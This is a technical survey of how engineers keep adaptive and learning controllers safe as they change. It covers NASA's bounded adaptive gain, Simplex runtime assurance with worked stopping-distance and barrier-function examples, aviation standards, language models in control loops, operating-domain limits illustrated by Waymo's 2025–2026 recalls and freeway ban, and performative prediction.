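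The circle criterion instead tests whether a loop stays stable when a gain varies in any way, however fast, between two limits. If the rocket passes, a fault in the learning rule can't destabilise it as long as the limits hold. This applies the idea behind robust control by treating the adaptive gain as one more uncertainty. The adaptive gain doesn't strictly meet the criterion's assumptions because it depends on past signals. The criterion also doesn't account for modelling errors elsewhere in the rocket. NASA used the results to judge whether the limits were reasonable, and could tighten them if they exceeded the available margin.

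The engineers also ran large sets of simulations that varied about 450 properties of the rocket and its environment. These were a weak test of adaptation, because the scheduled controller handled the variations and left little to correct. So the team wrote 48 extreme cases that would require adaptation. In one, the rocket's bending became unstable, and the engine steering oscillated beyond the limit at which the hardware would fail unless adaptation was on. Across the flight, adaptation increased gain margin by about 5 decibels on average and reduced phase margin, for which the guideline is 30 degrees, by about 5 degrees. VanZwieten and colleagues acknowledge that there could be failures nobody thought to simulate.

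From 2017 to 2022 the engineers repeated the main analyses as they updated their models of the rocket. The algorithm was part of a system that kept changing, and they didn't assume the earlier results still applied.

### Artemis I

The rocket first flew on 16 November 2022, without a crew. During the ascent, the adaptive gain mostly stayed within 10% of 1. It moved further from 1 only in yaw, between 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the two boosters were burning out and their thrust didn't match exactly. Engineers had expected a response then, and it stayed well within the range from their simulations.

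The gain was also more active in roll than the simulations had predicted. Later analysis suggested that the cause was friction in the bearings on which the main engines swivel, and simulations that included this friction also showed more activity. Engineers can therefore find errors in the model by reviewing a record of what an adaptive controller does.

The Artemis I flight is good evidence that the algorithm does no harm on a rocket that behaves as expected. It is much weaker evidence that the algorithm could save a rocket that doesn't, because the flight didn't test that. That claim still rests on the simulations and the F/A-18 flights.

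### Why NASA accepted this design

Before choosing an algorithm, the designers agreed that adaptation would supplement the fixed controller rather than replace it, that it would do little in normal flight, that its limits would correspond to ordinary stability margins, and that NASA could switch it off or remove it. These choices made the approval possible. Engineers could still use much of the classical analysis because the adaptive part adjusted only a single gain within known limits. If the assessment went badly, they could remove the adaptive part and fly the rocket with the fixed controller.

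An off switch is not enough. Adams could have disengaged the MH-96 when he took direct control, and Barshi and colleagues think this would probably have prevented the limit cycle. He seems to have forgotten to do so while dealing with several failures at once. Like the rocket, the NF-15B had a fixed controller underneath and limits on its weights, but its weights had no simple connection to the stability margins. VanZwieten and colleagues (2023) say that a "black box" with many adaptive gains would be hard to justify on a crewed rocket even if it performed better.

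Because its gain is limited, the rocket's controller can correct only moderate errors. In Dydek and colleagues' simulation, a tail surface kept a fifth of its effectiveness, so restoring its full effect would take five times the gain, while the rocket's early limit was a factor of two. A controller with enough freedom to handle such a fault can also destabilise a vehicle with no fault, so it needs other protection, such as a monitor that can hand control to a trusted backup.

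## Can a fixed monitor and a backup keep a learning controller safe?

Engineers can limit when a learning controller may act, instead of limiting how it changes as NASA did with its bounded adaptive gain. In runtime assurance, a monitor that never learns tracks the plant's state and switches control to a trusted backup before it is too late for the backup to prevent harm. This keeps the plant safe whatever the controller learns, provided engineers can measure the plant and model it accurately. The protection fails if the plant changes in a way the model leaves out.

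The best-known monitor-and-backup design is the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha and colleagues. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and the motto "using simplicity to control complexity" to a 2001 paper by Sha. Simplex was meant from the start for components that change. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally intended to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software online.

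### The states from which the backup can recover

A Simplex system has an unverified controller (here, the learner), a simple, verified backup, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module must switch while the backup can still prevent harm. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s and is five metres from a wall, it is too late for any backup to prevent the crash.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, therefore define the switching rule through a recoverable set. Suppose that a command $a$ takes the plant from state $s$ to state $f(s,a)$ in one time step, and that the backup would give the command $b(s)$. The recoverable set $R$ is the largest set that contains no unsafe states and satisfies

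$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, b(s)) \in R.$$

Once the plant is in $R$, the backup can keep it there indefinitely. The decision module carries out the learner's command $a$ if $f(s,a)$ lies in $R$, and otherwise carries out $b(s)$.

The safety proof is short. If the plant is in $R$ and the learner's command goes through, the next state is in $R$ because the decision module checked it. If the backup acts instead, the next state is in $R$ by definition. So a plant that starts in $R$ never leaves it.

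This proof does not depend on how the learner chose its command. The learner could be a recently retrained network, one that is still learning, or a random number generator. The proof therefore covers every possible update, unlike the proofs for adaptive controllers, which covered one update rule. An update can still make the system useless, because a learner that keeps proposing bad commands leaves the backup in control most of the time.

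### The same boundary on a dry road and a wet one

Suppose that a learner drives a car, the monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the backup brakes as hard as it can. If the backup needs $\tau$ seconds to take over and the brakes slow the car at a rate $a$, a car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car travels 2 m before the brakes act and 33.3 m afterwards, or 35.3 m in all. The monitor must switch before the obstacle is any closer than that.

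The calculation assumes the car holds its speed during the delay. If the learner accelerates at 3 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the car needs 36.4 m to stop. The designer should therefore set the boundary for the strongest acceleration the engine can produce, which retraining the software does not change.

If rain reduces the deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs 68.7 m to stop, but the monitor still switches at 35.3 m. The car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h, even though the backup brakes as designed and the learner and monitor behave as before. Simplex tolerates any change in the learner, but it tolerates changes in the plant only within the limits the model allows for.

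The designer could use the wet-road boundary all the time, as in robust control. The backup would then brake for anything within 68.7 m, even on dry roads, and the learner would seldom be in control in traffic. The alternative is to detect the change. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) add a second monitor that estimates how far the plant's motion departs from the model. The backup takes over if this estimate exceeds a threshold, even when the plant is far from the boundary. They prove that the estimate equals a smoothed version of the true discrepancy whatever commands the learner sends, so a faulty learner can't corrupt it. The backup is a robust controller (adaptive in one version) with a known bound on its errors after the switch.

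These guarantees hold only if the designer knows bounds on the discrepancies that physical failures can cause, the failures do not follow each other too quickly, and the sensors and actuators keep working. As with bursting, quiet operation also provides little information about the parameter that matters most, which for the car is tyre grip. A car cruising gently on a wet road moves almost exactly as it would on a dry one, because the tyres reach their limit only under hard braking or steering.

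Other kinds of enforcement share this dependence on a model. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys shields, which block or replace a learning agent's unsafe actions. Engineers compute a shield from a safety specification and a model of all the environment's safety-relevant dynamics. One method in the survey, by Fulton and Platzer, restricts the learner to actions proven safe until the environment departs from the model used in the proof. After that, the learner may choose other actions, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe.

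### Checking a plan instead of verifying the backup

A backup that only has to stop a car is easy to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) say in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct way to construct a trusted backup and switching rule for nonlinear plants. Their architecture allows both controllers to be unverified.

At each step the learner proposes one command, and the backup extends it into a complete plan. For the car, the plan might be to follow the learner's command for a tenth of a second, then brake to a halt and stay there. The decision module runs the plan through a model of the plant. It accepts the plan only if the plant stays within its limits throughout and would remain within them if the last command were repeated forever. If it accepts the plan, it stores it and carries out the first command. If the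 plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the plan it stored earlier.

The system therefore always has a checked plan to follow, provided it started with one. Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction, as for ordinary Simplex, but their proof requires only the decision module to be correct.

In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle at the same time. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, yet every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed was 1.7. A second set of simulations used F-16s whose backup was a set of collision-avoidance networks designed for two aircraft.

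| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex (limit 1,500 feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The usual safe separation is 500 feet, so the networks alone failed with three aircraft. With four, they were safe but made wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to the learner's target routes. Mehmood and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it does improve performance. But a model error that would be harmless at a separation of 5,342 feet could matter at 1,600 feet. A learner that improves at its task may spend more time near the boundary, where safety depends most on the model's accuracy.

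In the F-16 tests, the module checked plans with the same model that produced the simulated flights, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method works when its model is wrong. The tests also did not show that the module could check plans fast enough for a real fleet. On a laptop, the code simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating 15 aircraft one after another would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real fleet would need faster or parallel computation, or would have to fall back on stored plans more often.

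### Retraining the learner after a switch

In the original Simplex design, the learner stayed switched off after a failure until somebody re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues retrain the learner while the backup controls the plant, then let it resume control. During retraining, the learner keeps proposing commands, but the plant doesn't execute them. A simulation works out what each command would have done, and the training algorithm penalises any that would have taken the plant outside the recoverable set.

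One test of this approach used a simulated rover driving between obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to brake. Adding a safety gap of 0.2 m and 0.01 m for blind spots between the sensors gives 0.41 m, and the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within that distance. The learner gets control back only once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

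In 10,000 runs, the backup took over in 456 and the learner received about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then ran several versions of the learner from the same 1,000 starting points without the backup, and stopped each run at the first command that would have triggered a switch.

| Updates after initial training | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that reached the target | Runs that timed out |
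|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

The final version is much better than the first, but the improvement wasn't steady. After 20,000 updates, the rover timed out more often than before, and its average score had fallen slightly. The monitor's guarantee didn't depend on any update being an improvement. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the figures don't show how the retrained rover would do elsewhere.

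The second test used a simulated insulin pump with a deliberately undertrained learner. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the backup turns the pump off. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The guarantee covers only low blood sugar. The recoverable set in this test does not account for high blood sugar, which turning off the pump cannot correct.

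The way a learner trains behind the monitor also affects whether it learns to propose safe commands. Phan and colleagues tested this on a balancing pendulum. When the monitor replaced an unrecoverable command with the backup's, some learners trained on the backup's command. These learners proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Other learners trained on their own rejected commands, with a penalty, and proposed no unrecoverable commands in testing. A controller that has learned only behind a monitor may therefore be unsafe without it.

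### Making the smallest correction

Switching replaces the learner's command completely. A control barrier function allows a smaller intervention. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, give the standard definition. Let the plant obey $x' = f(x) + g(x)u$, and describe the safe set by a function $h$ that is positive or zero inside it and negative outside. Then $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every point of the safe set, some available command $u$ satisfies

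$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The first term is the change without any control, and the second is the change due to the command. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero at zero, so $h$ may fall quickly deep inside the safe set, more slowly near the edge, and not at all on the edge. A safety filter replaces the learner's command with the closest one that satisfies the inequality, and leaves the command unchanged if it already does.

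For the car, ignoring the delay, let $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the inequality becomes a limit on the car's acceleration:

$$u \;\le\; a\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 m/s with $a = 6$, the filter lets the learner accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the obstacle is 60 m away. It requires braking of at least 1 m/s² at 50 m, at least 4 m/s² at 40 m, and the full 6 m/s² at 33.3 m. Passengers feel the car brake gradually harder instead of stopping suddenly.

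The filter uses the same value of $a$ as the switching rule, so it fails in the same way. On the wet road, the car at 50 m needs 66.7 m to stop, but the filter requires only gentle braking. The inequality can also become impossible to satisfy. In this example full braking always satisfies it while $h$ isn't negative, but Mehmood and colleagues point out that for other systems the optimisation may have no solution at some step, which leaves the plant unprotected. Barrier functions that are easier to compute may forbid many safe actions. Könighofer and colleagues describe one method whose barrier functions must be overly conservative because it allows only a simple mathematical form.

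### An aviation standard and a taxiing aircraft

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned the idea into a specification for unmanned aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It calls the unverified part a complex function and the backup a recovery function. Its first example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that takes control from the pilot, who is the complex function, when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

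The standard defines coverage as the overlap between the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Designers work out the first set of conditions, then the second, and may use the system only where the two overlap. By this rule, a car whose backup works only on dry roads must not drive in the rain. Designers also have to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

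ASTM lists being able to upgrade the complex function after certification as a benefit. The monitor and recovery function stay the same, so less of the approval should need to change. When the committee wrote the standard, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions, so following the standard was not enough to get approval.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor and the recovery function need the same level of assurance as the task requires of the complex function. The design therefore saves verification work only if these parts are simpler than the learner. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, questions whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify.

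In Cofer's demonstration, a neural network estimated an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline from camera images and guided the steering. Three monitors estimated the same position by conventional means, using GPS, edge detection in images and inertial sensors, and the system relied on whichever of these estimates had the highest confidence. It could then make the aircraft continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover. This matters because halting is not a safe backup everywhere, and an aircraft stopped on a runway may be in danger from other traffic.

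Cofer's team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports individual runs but no failure rate, so the demonstration shows that the design can work, but not how often it does. The edge-detection monitor uses images, as the network does, so glare could mislead both. Glare doesn't affect GPS or inertial sensors.

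Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has since tested machine-learning taxi systems on a Cessna Caravan with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The aim was to establish what regulators should require of such systems.

### A language model in the loop

All these methods need a state the monitor can measure, a limit engineers can define in terms of that state, enough time to act, and a backup that remains valid. How well a system with a language model meets these conditions depends on what the model controls.

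| Condition | Language model that sets targets for a machine | Language model that changes software or gives advice |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Usually, with the machine's existing sensors | Only in part, since no sensor shows what a user will do with advice |
| Statable limit | Yes, unless the model writes the limit itself | Often only in words, such as "not misleading" |
| Enough time | Yes, if a fast controller runs between the model's outputs | Yes before the action, but often not afterwards |
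| Valid backup | A safe stop, where the machine has one | Refusing or undoing the action, which may also do harm |

Even with a machine, the first condition can fail. If a learned camera system supplies the distance to the obstacle, the monitor depends on a learning component, and retraining that component can move the boundary. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this by extending Simplex from control to perception.

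Du and Chan's September 2026 survey concentrates on machines. In most of the systems they describe, the language model sets targets, limits or controller settings every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller runs the fast loop. They write the model's output as $\theta = \theta^* + \delta$, where $\theta^*$ is the ideal setting and $\delta$ is the error. If the controller's command changes by at most $c$ per unit change in the setting, the error changes the command by at most $c|\delta|$.

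Control theorists know how to deal with bounded disturbances. Take the balancing machine under its stronger controller and add a disturbance $w$, so that $x' = -2x + w$. If $|w|$ never exceeds $W$, then

$$|x(t)| \le e^{-2t}|x(0)| + \frac{W}{2}.$$

The effect of the starting lean fades, and the disturbance can keep the machine leaning by at most $W/2$. This property is called input-to-state stability. If the fast loop has it and the language model's errors are bounded, the whole system stays within a bound that grows with the size of the errors.

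Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", and later concede that the errors aren't yet bounded. A language model can assign equally high probabilities to right and wrong outputs, so those probabilities don't reveal its error rate. The survey assumes only that large errors are improbable, which is much weaker than a bound. If the model chooses a setting once a minute and its error exceeds the assumed limit once in 1,000 times, it will make an average of 1.4 excessive errors a day. Updating the model may also change the error rate, so the developer would have to estimate it again.

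A simple remedy is to reject any setting outside a fixed range. The error then can't exceed the width of the range, whichever version of the model is running. Limits on the Moon rocket's adaptive gain made that gain acceptable in the same way. Engineers must still show that the fast loop is safe at every setting in the range and during changes between settings, since switching between stable controllers can make the system unstable. The model's slowness helps because the plant often has time to recover between changes. But Du and Chan report that few researchers have analysed stability when a language model triggers the switches, and that guarantees weaken as the model comes closer to the fast loop. Models that send commands directly to a robot have essentially no formal guarantees of their own and depend on an external filter.

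In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulated a lane-keeping car that used a language model to translate a user's instructions into controller settings, including an initial guess at the road's friction. The user insisted that the road was dry when it was icy. The initial guesses averaged between 0.82 and 0.90, while the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Measurements during the drive brought the estimate down to about 0.35, and the car stayed safe in 94% to 100% of the tests, depending on the language model.

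The protection came from measuring friction, which the braking monitor in the earlier example didn't do. Correcting the guess took time, because the estimator averages the guess with the measurements and gives more weight to the less uncertain values. If the guess is 0.9 and every measurement is 0.35, one measurement moves the estimate halfway when both are equally uncertain. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for the guess and 0.3 for a measurement, both used in the study's tests, moving it halfway takes 36 measurements. A confident wrong guess therefore leaves the controller with the wrong friction for longer. The language model also helps define the safe set in this design, and measuring friction can't correct a limit that the model has misinterpreted.

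*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, also puts Simplex around such systems. The learning component keeps control only while the assumptions behind the safety argument hold, so a monitor has to check the operating conditions as well as the state.

For software and advice, there is often no function $h$ to calculate. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that checks changes to cloud infrastructure before an AI agent can make them. The gate enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement about whether a change is a mistake is still probabilistic and depends on calibration. If a language model makes that judgement, the monitor is a learning component too. The Simplex proof requires a check that never allows a command leading outside the recoverable set. Each new version of the judging model would need new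 evidence of how often it allows such commands.

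## Does limiting the operating conditions help when the component itself changes?

Operating limits help with a changing component if somebody knows which conditions have become dangerous and the machine can detect them. They don't make an update safe in the conditions that are still allowed. An operating limit checks only the circumstances in which the learner acts, whereas the monitors in the previous section checked what it was about to do.

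SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls these limits the operational design domain, meaning the conditions engineers designed a system for, including the weather, place, time of day, and kind of road and traffic. The first two rows below come from *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) and give the 2019 and 2020 limits for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. The other three rows are invented examples of what a full specification might add.

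| Condition | Limit | How the car can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A defined part of metropolitan Phoenix | Position and map |
| Road | Speed limit of 45 mph or less | Map |
| Rain | Less than 5 mm per hour | Rain sensor, weather service |
| Visibility | At least 150 metres | Cameras and lidar |
| Equipment | All sensors working | Self-test |

When a condition goes outside its limit, the car has to stop somewhere safe or hand over to a backup.

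### Defining the domain through data

Aircraft designers have long written down a flight envelope, the combinations of speed and altitude at which an aircraft may fly. For a learned component, engineers also have to know whether the training examples cover that envelope, because the component's behaviour comes from them. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, gives the example of a component used only during take-off. Its written domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data from take-offs below sea level to train a network on, so the network's domain starts at sea level. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, and if nobody considered them when writing the domain, the component will meet conditions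 outside it.

Kaakai and colleagues also classify the data a component can encounter. Outliers lie outside the domain, and a range check catches them. Two other categories pass the check. An "inlier" is an error that looks normal, such as an altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000. "Novelty" data satisfy every written limit only because the engineers left out of the description a parameter that would have rightly excluded them.

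Torens, Jünger and colleagues tested a domain monitor in flight (*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, 2025). Their network looked for people on an air taxi's landing pad. A drone stood in for the air taxi, and mannequins stood in for the people. They limited the network's domain to altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical and a fenced area of one airfield. They based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgement. The monitor compared the drone's sensor readings with the limits and marked the network's output as untrustworthy when any reading fell outside them.

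Twelve flights, some deliberately outside the limits, produced 6,993 images, of which the researchers labelled 587 by hand. Across the labelled images, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. Inside the domain, 96% of its detections were correct and it found 87% of the mannequins. It still missed about one mannequin in eight there, although a hovering aircraft can check several images before it lands. The monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested whether it could identify bad images but not whether it could prevent a bad landing.

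For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so these readings were all within limits, but the images were blurred, which fits the definition of novelty data. A second monitor compared four properties of the images with those of the training images. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of disorder) were much the same with and without tape, but the amount of edges was at most 0.01 with tape and at least 0.1 without it. The researchers could detect the blur because one of the properties they had chosen happened to reveal it.

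### Why the same domain can become unsafe

Let $D$ be the written domain and $f$ the network, which turns an input $x$ into an action $f(x)$. Let $E(f)$ be the set of inputs for which that action is safe. Operation inside the domain is safe if

$$D \subseteq E(f).$$

A domain monitor checks that $x$ lies in $D$. Retraining replaces $f$ with a new network $f'$, and $D \subseteq E(f')$ may not hold. In the landing-pad example, the altitude and speed monitors would give the same readings even if the new network never detected anybody. The image monitor would need new thresholds after retraining, because it compares images with the training set, which may have changed.

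Average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose a car meets people on the road in two conditions, both inside its operating domain, and retraining changes how often it fails to detect them.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Misses per 10,000 before retraining | Misses per 10,000 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary streets | 99% | 10 | 5 |
| Roadworks at night | 1% | 20 | 200 |
| All encounters | 100% | 10.1 | 6.95 |

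The new version misses 31% fewer people overall but ten times as many at roadworks. If 1% of misses on ordinary streets and 20% of misses at roadworks injure someone, injuries rise from about 14 to 45 per million encounters.

A test on 1,000 randomly chosen encounters would include about ten at roadworks, and the new version would have an 82% chance of passing all ten. The developer needs 149 encounters at roadworks, or nearly 15,000 chosen at random, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss there. Testing each condition separately takes far fewer encounters, but somebody has to think of roadworks at night as a condition. Once the developer knows about the problem, they can remove roadworks from the domain, and the new version is then better than the old one everywhere it still drives.

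Something similar happened to Waymo in 2025. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The report doesn't say whether the change involved retraining. But school buses were within the domain before and after the update, and the change made an older rule in another part of the software dangerous. Waymo counted 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

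An update can also remove a defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for example, covers Waymo software that predates a November 2024 release. But the operating domain does not show whether the update a developer has just installed removes a defect or introduces one.

### Domains in words and domains in networks

Some engineers go further and doubt that a written domain can describe where a network works, even before an update. A network responds to patterns in its inputs that may not correspond to the conditions people name, such as rain, daylight or a type of road. Tape on the lens affected the person detector while altitude stayed the same, and Cofer's taxiing network, trained on morning images, went wrong on the same runway at four in the afternoon. On this view, the set that matters is $E(f)$, which a developer can only sample because nobody can list it for a large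 network.

Kaakai and colleagues supply much of a good defense of written domains. They attribute most novelty data to an incomplete description, which can be fixed by finding the missing parameter and adding it. Adding time of day would have been enough for the taxiing network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition, which Torens and colleagues quote, already covers each parameter's distribution as well as its range, and allows the limits on one parameter to depend on another. The agency's guidance also calls for monitoring inputs against both the range and the distribution. With a written domain, a regulator can also order a company to stay off freeways, and an outsider can see whether it complies. Neither would be possible with a boundary that exists only in a network's weights.

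The reply works better for a frozen network than for one that keeps changing. Developers need experience with a particular $f$ to add the missing parameters, and each retraining can change which parameters matter. They therefore need both the written domain, which defines where the system may operate, and new tests of every version to check whether it still works there.

### Waymo's freeways in 2026

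By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 841 (82%) fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. By these figures, the cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. An earlier edition of the Waymo data hub used human benchmarks for surface streets, and a comparison with such benchmarks doesn't measure how the cars do on freeways.

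On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

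The problem came back, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Three of the cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. A day later another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A department spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, though Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*,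 notes that the order covered only California.

Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes, and again over cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. At the end of November it still had no software remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim measure.

| Problem | Limit on operation | Software fix |
|---|---|---|
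| School buses, 2025 | None in Waymo's report | Began six weeks after the first known event |
| Flooded roads, April 2026 | Tighter weather limits and map changes on all cars by 20 April | Still in development when Waymo filed the recall |
| Freeway construction, May 2026 | One day after the Bay Area incidents | Began four weeks after the restriction |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Six days from the Route 101 incident to California's order | None by 30 November |

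The flood case is in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A restriction is quick because nobody has to find the cause first. A car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a freeway construction zone, whatever is wrong with its software. A software fix needs a diagnosis, a new version and tests. It also changes the component again, so it may fail or cause a new problem. The school-bus fix may be an example. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo installed it.

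The freeway restriction was also much broader than the defect. Excluding only construction zones would have restricted the cars less, but they would have had to recognise the zones, which was part of what they were failing to do. Freeways, however, are marked on the map. The cars had to be able to check the limit without the faulty component, just as a backup must not depend on the controller it replaces. School buses are harder to exclude in this way because they can appear on almost any street, although Waymo could have kept its cars away from schools at certain hours.

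Restrictions also take away a service and may send the cars onto other roads with other risks. These restrictions came only after the cars had entered lanes where people were working.

### Do 270 million miles describe the current software?

The total mileage covers many software releases, including the ones that drove past school buses. It ends in June, so it can't include the software that was on the road in November. Waymo breaks the miles down by city, but none of the four data files listed in its data hub's release notes (Waymo, 2025) is described as separating them by software release.

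Independent researchers also pool data from different software releases. Webull reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving. It found lower crash rates in three cities and a rate 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Outsiders can sort the crashes by version to some extent, because federal crash reports have a field for it. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* lists "5th Generation ADS, Version 10" for one freeway crash and records that the car was within its operating domain. But calculating a crash rate for each version also requires knowing how many miles each version drove.

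*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes of all kinds between June 2025 and April 2026, across three software versions and four cities. It estimates the distance driven, about 116 million miles, from totals that Waymo published. On those figures, San Francisco had 7.0 crashes per million miles and Phoenix had 2.9. A version that drove more in Phoenix would therefore look safer than an equally safe version that drove more in San Francisco.

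Waymo's figures show how little can be learned about rare events from one release's mileage. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over the 271 million miles, or one in 4.7 million miles. By the zero-failure calculation used earlier, a release needs about 14 million miles without such a crash to support the claim that it is no worse than human drivers. The fleet drove roughly 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so that would take about four weeks if every car ran the same release. Showing that one release has 95% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would take about 280 million miles without one, which is more than the whole 271 million. Less serious injuries are common enough that a large increase would show up within weeks.

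The pooled record is better evidence about how Waymo develops and updates its software than about any one version. It includes good updates and bad ones, and the average over all of them was far safer than human driving. If Waymo keeps updating its software the same way and its cars drive in similar conditions, the next release will probably be safer than human drivers too. That inference is much weaker for freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, which the cars began using only in 2025. The record also can't rule out a hazard that hasn't caused a crash yet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they wouldn't change its injury-crash figures.

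## When does retraining settle if the model changes its own data?

Retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to each change in the model. Many models affect the data on which developers later retrain them. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, the high rate makes default more likely. Applicants may also rearrange their finances to get a better score. The bank then trains its next model on people who have reacted to the current one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles.

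### Stable models and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters. The distribution map $D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model $\theta$, and the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a data point $z$. In repeated risk minimisation, the developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, and fits the next model to them:

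$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would produce:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

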